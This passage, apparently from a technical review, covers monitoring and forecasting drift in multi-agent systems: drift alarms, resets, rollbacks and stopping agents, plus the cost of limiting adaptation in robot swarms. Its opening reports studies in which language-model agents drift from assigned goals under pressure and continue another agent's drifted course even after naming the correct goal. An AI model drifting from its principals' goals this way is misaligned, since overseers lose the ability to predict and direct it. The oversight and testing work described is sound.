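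Results were more varied when Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) measured drift in real language-model agents. They told agents to manage a simulated share portfolio either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news and emails to press them towards the opposite goal. They scored drift by comparing the agent's investments with those it made in a baseline run without the pressure. All four models drifted to some degree, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. More forceful instructions greatly reduced drift in every model.

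*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and some identified the correct goal but still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In the main takeover test, every model continued the same drifted run, so it's unclear how often models would inherit drift from other runs.

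An agent that passes every probe when its memory is empty can still drift after it reads another agent's work. Handovers and shared logs could spread this drift to many agents at once and make their behaviour correlated. Probes should therefore also test copies of agents with their inherited histories intact.

Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the responses of small open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1 during a conversation. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level, and reminders of the goal generally lowered it. The researchers estimated this level by relating each change in divergence to its current size, and took a negative relationship as a sign that something was pulling the model back. But random readings around a slowly rising trend would produce one too. The conversations also lasted only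 about ten turns, so the study can't rule out slow drift over days or weeks.

Longer runs are harder to interpret. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five groups of agents for 15 days from the same starting conditions. Four groups each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population, and the groups had visibly diverged within the first week. Agents also behaved differently in the mixed group than in the group that used only their model. However, each group had only one run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

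The ten repeated runs by Alisch and colleagues are more useful for setting a baseline, because they show how much a measurement normally varies between runs. They classified each pair of agents every hour as never in contact, in contact for less than seven consecutive hours, in contact for at least seven, or no longer in contact. The hourly probability that a pair in contact for less than seven hours stopped was 0.565, with a standard deviation of 0.037 between runs. A pair that had stopped resumed contact with probability 0.014. Of 37 measurements of the whole world, 32 were stable across the runs.

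A designer could use these figures to check a new run of the same group. If 70 per cent of recent contacts fell silent each hour, the run would be more than three standard deviations from the baseline. But changing the language model or the set of personalities often changed the network considerably, so the baseline wouldn't apply to another group. The agents also had no task, and the researchers expect agents with shared work to keep more of their contacts.

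### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to re-estimate the model. It is appropriate if the probes show that the agents haven't changed, or have changed slightly but the forecast is still within tolerance. The CUSUM test provides a first estimate of the new average, which is 22 + 23/9 = 24.6 agents in the example with nine readings. The modeller then has to measure the switching rates again, because many pairs of rates would give the same average.

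Re-estimating after every alarm can keep shifting the baseline, so the designer should limit how far the revisions can move the forecast in total. In the two-task example, that limit could be the original tolerance of ten agents.

If the revisions keep going in the same direction, or the probes show that the agents are still changing, the next response is to tighten the limits on step size, simultaneous updates or total change. Regularly reminding a language-model agent of its goal can also reduce drift. In Dongre and colleagues' experiments, reminders lowered the estimated steady divergence of one small Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6. This reduction is modest, so reminders alone may not bring a group back within tolerance.

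A reset is better when the changes are in the agents' memories. If copies with their current memories respond differently to the probes, while copies with empty memories respond as they did originally, that would suggest the changes are there. The reset also has to cover inherited histories. In Rath's simulations, resetting drifting agents and giving agents examples of their early behaviour also helped, but the simulations aren't a reliable guide to the size of the benefits.

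If agents with empty memories also respond differently, the designer should restore an earlier version of whatever has changed, such as the parameters, instructions or tools, which is possible only if someone has kept that version. An outside provider may change a model without notice and may not offer the old one. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected models whose parameters are publicly available. A designer who uses such a model can keep a copy and run it without the provider.

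The last response is to stop the agents. Stopping them is justified when the forecast is outside its tolerance and the designer can't find the cause, or when the agents change faster than anyone can measure them. The designer should decide beforehand how large an error requires a stop and who has the authority to order one. A large error may justify stopping before trying the milder responses. If the average on task A jumped to 30, for example, the CUSUM test would typically take about three readings to raise an alarm, and by then the forecast would have been at the edge of its tolerance for an hour or more.

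After any response, the designer restarts the test with both sums at half the threshold (10 agents in this example) so that the test detects a failed response sooner. If the average is still 24, the alarm goes off after about six readings instead of ten, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

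## Weighing lost capability against predictability

Limiting and monitoring agents takes effort, and limits can also reduce what the agents achieve. Some restrictions don't reduce performance, as when modular controllers outperformed neural ones on real robots. But agents that can't adapt will usually do worse when conditions change, and the designer has to decide whether a better forecast is worth that loss.

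### The cost of a fixed release rate

Lerman, in *A Model of Adaptation in Collaborative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives equations from which a designer can calculate the loss. The task is the stick pulling described earlier, which takes two robots. Instead of waiting a set time for a partner, a robot holding a stick lets go with a constant probability per unit of time, called the release rate γ. If n is the share of robots that are searching and the rest are holding sticks, then

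dn/dt = −n[1 − β(1 − n)] + βRn(1 − n) + γ(1 − n)

Here β is the number of robots per stick. R is how likely a searching robot is to grip a stick that another robot is holding, compared with a free one. In trials with two real robots, R was 0.35. It is below 1 because the robot holding the stick blocks some angles of approach.

The first term describes searching robots that find a free stick and start to hold it. The second describes successful pulls, which send the waiting robot back to searching, and the third describes robots that give up. One unit of time is the average time a robot takes to find a stick when all the sticks are free, which is about 12.5 seconds with four sticks. The experimenters replace every stick that the robots pull out.

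The number of sticks pulled out per unit of time, divided by the number of sticks, is β²Rn(1 − n). For a given β, this is highest when half the robots are searching. Setting n = 1/2 and dn/dt = 0 gives the best release rate:

γ = 1 − β(1 + R)/2

With one robot per stick, the best rate is 0.325. At that rate, with four sticks, a robot holds on for about 38 seconds on average if its partner never arrives. The best rate falls to zero at β = 2/(1 + R), or 1.48 robots per stick, and above this critical value robots should never let go.

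Lerman's adaptive robots count the sticks and robots they see, keep the counts in a memory window and put the ratio into this formula. If the designer instead fixes the rate at 0.325 and half the robots then fail (β = 0.5), the best rate is 0.6625, so the remaining robots hold on for too long. Only 36 per cent of them are searching, and they pull out 7.5 per cent fewer sticks than robots that adjust. The failure itself reduces output far more, by 75 per cent even if the remaining robots adjust perfectly, because output depends on β².

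The loss can be much larger if the group starts near the critical value. But a designer who expects failures can choose a fixed rate that works fairly well both before and after they happen. The table compares robots that use fixed rates with robots that always adjust to the best rate.

| Robots per stick, before and after half fail | Fixed release rate | Output lost before | Output lost after |
|---|---|---|---|
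| 1.0, then 0.5 | 0.325 (best before the failure) | 0% | 7.5% |
| 1.0, then 0.5 | 0.48 (compromise) | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.4, then 0.7 | 0.055 (best before the failure) | 0% | 38% |
| 1.4, then 0.7 | 0.30 (compromise) | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The fair comparison for an adaptive group is the fixed setting that does best over the whole range of expected conditions. Comparing the group with a fixed setting chosen for only one condition can make adaptation look much more valuable than it is.

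Lerman reports that adaptation improves the rate of stick pulling by up to 15 per cent. This figure comes from solving the model, and Lerman says nobody had tested adaptive stick pulling in an experiment. It also seems to be an absolute difference rather than a percentage gain. With three robots per stick and R = 0.75, the equations give an output of 1.04 for adjusting robots and 0.89 for robots with a fixed release rate of 1, a difference of 0.15 and a gain of 17 per cent. But the best fixed rate in that case is zero, which the adjusting robots would also choose, so a designer who knew the number of robots and sticks would gain nothing from adaptation.

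### When adaptation makes a group more predictable

Limiting adaptation doesn't always improve the forecast. At any β below 1.48, Lerman's adjusting robots keep half the group searching, so a forecaster can predict a share of 0.50 without knowing how many sticks there are. If the release rate is fixed at 0.325, the share is 0.50 with one stick per robot and 0.36 with two, so the forecaster has to know the number of sticks.

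This difference affects how many robots the designer needs. Suppose the designer wants at least ten robots searching, with a margin of two standard deviations, and there may be between one and two sticks per robot. If the robots are treated as independent, which is only roughly true because they work in pairs, the designer needs 32 robots if they adjust their rate, or 46 if the rate is fixed.

The adaptation works this well because the robots correct for something the forecaster doesn't know. It also depends on how accurate their observations are. If every robot overestimated β by 20 per cent when there was one robot per stick, the share of robots searching would be 0.44 instead of 0.50. Lerman's model leaves out differences between the robots' observations, and the paper lists the effect of these differences as an open question.

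Another way of adapting could make the same task harder to forecast. Lerman mentions simulations by Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa in which learning improved stick pulling by allowing robots to specialise. An equation that gives every robot the same release rate would not describe such a group. Even under Lerman's rule, the average holding time halves when half the robots fail, so a forecast of how long individual robots will wait would be wrong.

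### Pricing an uncertain forecast

To compare predictability with capability, a designer can express both as a number of agents. Take a job that needs at least ten agents on task A, again with a margin of two standard deviations. If a share p of the group works on task A and the agents act independently, the group size N must satisfy

Np − 2√(Np(1 − p)) ≥ 10

If the designer knows p is 0.20, the group needs 88 agents. Fifty would be enough on average, and the other 38 cover chance fluctuations. If adaptation means p could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the designer has to plan for 0.15, which takes 119 agents. The uncertainty adds 31 agents, an increase of 35 per cent.

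Adaptation that causes this uncertainty must therefore raise output per agent by about 35 per cent just to keep the guaranteed output per agent deployed the same as before. The required increase is larger if the designer can't add agents. With p = 0.15, a group of 88 guarantees only 6.5 agents on the task, so each would have to do 54 per cent more work to match the output of ten.

| What the designer knows about the share on task A | Agents needed | Rise in output per agent needed to break even |
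|---|---|---|
| It is 0.20 | 88 | None |
| It is between 0.175 and 0.225 | 101 | 15% |
| It is between 0.15 and 0.25 | 119 | 35% |
| It averages 0.20, but any two agents have a correlation of 0.02 | 145 | 65% |
| It averages 0.20, but any two agents have a correlation of 0.1 | No number is enough | None is enough |

A partial limit can be worthwhile. Halving the range of possible shares saves 18 of the 31 extra agents while still letting agents adapt within the narrower range.

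Correlation is much harder to offset. With the correlation of 0.1 from the shared-log example, two standard deviations of the share exceed its average of 20 percentage points however many agents there are. Adding agents therefore can't provide the margin, and the designer has to reduce the correlation.

*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* builds a similar trade-off into training. Its objective combines the task reward with penalties for departing from the population-level equation, and the controller's outputs have fixed bounds. The weight of the penalties sets how much reward is worth giving up for a closer match to the equation. A designer could train several controllers with different weights and compare their task performance and forecast errors.

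### Measured comparisons

Several studies compare fixed and adaptive groups, but most measure only performance. Castello, Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Adaptive Foraging for Simulated and Real Robotic Swarms*, gave five e-pucks the job of keeping a nest stocked with food. The target was five food tokens, and the researchers withdrew food at a rate that changed every four minutes, for a total of 27 tokens over 20 minutes. A waiting robot checks the shortage S every second and goes out to forage with probability

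P = Sⁿ/(Sⁿ + θⁿ)

Here n sets how steeply the probability rises with the shortage, and no longer means the share searching. The threshold θ is the shortage at which the probability is one half. In the fixed group, θ was always 3.3. In the adaptive group, each robot moved its own θ up or down in steps of 1, depending on whether the shortage was shrinking or growing.

The fixed group ran out of food in all five runs, while the adaptive group kept the nest supplied in four out of five. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Both groups had about the same number of robots working on average. The adaptive group's food level also varied less from run to run, which suggests that the group was more predictable. But Castello and colleagues didn't forecast the food level, so they couldn't measure forecast error.

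Much of the difference came from traffic around the nest. Waiting robots blocked others that were bringing food. When food ran low, the adaptive robots became more likely to leave, which cleared the way. Robots in the adaptive group were stuck for an average of 32 seconds each, compared with 187 seconds in the fixed group. A rate equation without a state for blocked robots would not have predicted this benefit.

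The fixed group was also a weak comparison, because the researchers tried only one threshold on the real robots and drew each robot's n at random from 2 to 9. In simulation, fixed groups survived in 17 per cent of runs when every robot had n = 2, but in up to 70 per cent with a steeper response. Adaptive groups survived in more than 90 per cent of runs with n = 2 or n = 9. A better fixed setting would therefore have closed much, but not all, of the gap.

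Castello and colleagues then simplified the adaptive rule by removing n, so that a robot forages whenever the shortage reaches its threshold. The simplified group survived in 95 per cent of simulated runs, and a modeller would have one less difference between robots to model. However, its survival rate fell as the researchers added noise to the robots' readings of the food level, because the noise affected the thresholds as well as each decision to forage.

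*Strategic Sacrifice* (Ramshanker, Ko and Nagpal, 2024) compares fixed and switching roles in robots that inspect a structure. Each robot estimates its position from its movements, and the errors build up until the robot is lost and can't do useful work. A robot can instead become a localiser, which uses all its computing power to find its exact position. A localiser does no inspection, but it can correct the position estimate of any robot it meets.

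The researchers recorded ten climbing robots on a metal cylinder, one at a time, then replayed the paths in 30 arrangements to test three rules. With fixed roles, the robots were productive 2 per cent of the time. This rose to 13.8 per cent when each lost robot stopped to find its own position, and to 27.8 per cent when the robots also helped one another and adjusted how often they switched roles.

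The result for fixed roles says little about the value of adaptation, because that group had no localisers, so a lost robot stayed lost. The paper's own equation allows a fairer comparison. If a fixed share f of the group are localisers, the productivity per robot is

(1 − f)/(1 + c/f), where c = r_L(N − 1)/(2r_int)

Here r_L is the rate at which robots get lost, N is the number of robots and r_int is the rate of meetings in the whole group. For 30 robots that get lost at a rate of 0.04 per second, with one meeting per second, the best share of localisers is 38 per cent and productivity is 0.25. With ten meetings per second, the best share is 19 per cent and productivity is 0.62. If the designer keeps the share at 38 per cent when meetings rise from one to ten per second, the group loses 13 per cent of its achievable output. If the share stays at 19 per cent when meetings fall from ten to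 one per second, the loss is 19 per cent. Both losses are substantial, but far smaller than the replayed comparison suggests.

This study also tested a population-level model, whose equation for fixed roles closely matched 900 simulated runs of a well-mixed group, although the paper gives no figure for the error. Groups that switched roles mostly did better than their equation predicted, partly because the simulated robots could also correct small errors before getting lost. The results of these groups depended less on the initial number of localisers, so a forecaster would need to know less about how they started.

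Ramshanker and colleagues didn't compare the equations with the replayed paths, where some robots rarely met others. In one replay, productivity rose from 0.30 to 0.38 when a centrally placed robot started as a localiser. A model that tracks only the number of localisers can't account for where they are.

Other comparisons, which concern performance rather than forecast error, suggest that the benefit of adaptation depends heavily on the task. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), a person steers a swarm and can adjust how it holds together. A fixed formation was enough to push an object across open space, but when one trial made two different demands, adjusting the formation determined whether the swarm succeeded. In *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that adjusted the strength of their responses formed more accurate patterns than agents with fixed settings,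 but took longer, especially for square patterns. Adaptation improved accuracy only slightly when the researchers varied the size of the swarm.

*Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021) compared a simulation with real robots that learned to gather in the light. In both, about 40 per cent of the robots ended up there, so an individual-level simulation can forecast how a learning group ends up divided. But the paper compares the learning robots with random placement, which would put only 6 per cent in the light, and this doesn't show how they would perform against a well-designed fixed controller.

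### Learning agents

Jung and colleagues measured performance and the accuracy of their theory, using 16,000 simulated agents and 16 runs for each setting. Both got worse when teaching was too fast, so limiting how fast agents are taught makes the theory more accurate without reducing performance.

Random changes to the agents' settings involve a real trade-off. These changes let the group discover better settings, but they also keep the agents different from one another. If λ₀ is the effective learning rate, which rises with the teaching rate, the theory gives

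(lasting variance of the settings) × (time needed to discover a better setting) = 1/λ₀

In one example, the variance is 0.022 and the time is about 1,100 units. Cutting the frequency of random changes to a quarter would halve the variance but double the time. Faster teaching improves both, up to the limit on its rate.

In the resource-sharing groups that Johnson studied, learning reduced overloads when there were places for more than about half the agents, and increased them when there were fewer. Groups of varied language models that didn't learn generally fell between the learning groups and independent agents. Letting the agents sense one another showed the opposite pattern to learning. In groups of 15, it lowered the overload rate by 12 percentage points when there were six places but raised it by nine points when there were ten. Johnson calculated the results for independent agents and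 identical learners without running those groups, so the study doesn't test those forecasts.

### When a limit is worth its cost

A limit on adaptation is most valuable when a wrong forecast leads to a serious failure. Suppose adaptation raises average output by 10 per cent, but also raises the chance of a serious failure on any given day from 1 to 5 per cent. The limit is worthwhile if each failure loses more than 2.5 days' output, because 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. But the designer has to check what would cause failures. In Castello and colleagues' experiment, the robots that couldn't adapt were the ones that ran out of food, so a stricter limit would have made failure more likely.

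Limits also reduce output less when the environment changes slowly, because output usually changes little near the best setting. If 10 per cent of the stick-pulling robots fail and the release rate stays at 0.325, the group loses only 0.3 per cent of its potential output, compared with 7.5 per cent when half fail. A designer who can issue a new version after each 10 per cent change would therefore lose almost no output. This wouldn't work for the foraging robots, whose conditions changed every four minutes. When the environment changes quickly, it is better to let agents adapt by a rule that the designer can include in the model.

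The case for limits is also stronger in large groups. Guaranteeing 100 agents on task A takes 598 agents if the share is 0.20 and 802 if it could be as low as 0.15. The percentage increase is about the same as in the smaller example, but the uncertainty now requires 204 extra agents instead of 31. That is about twice as many as chance fluctuations require, whereas in the smaller group it was slightly fewer. Measuring the transition rates takes no more work for a large group than for a small one, and the number of agents saved grows with the size of the group. With only five or ten agents, chance makes the group hard to forecast anyway, and the designer can simulate each agent individually.

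When the choice is unclear, the designer can run the group with and without the limit under the full range of expected conditions, recording the output per agent and the share of agents on each task. If adaptation raises output per agent by 12 per cent but widens the possible share on a task from exactly 0.20 to between 0.175 and 0.225, the gain is less than the 15 per cent needed to break even. The designer should then keep the limit, unless it is acceptable for the task to have fewer than ten agents occasionally.
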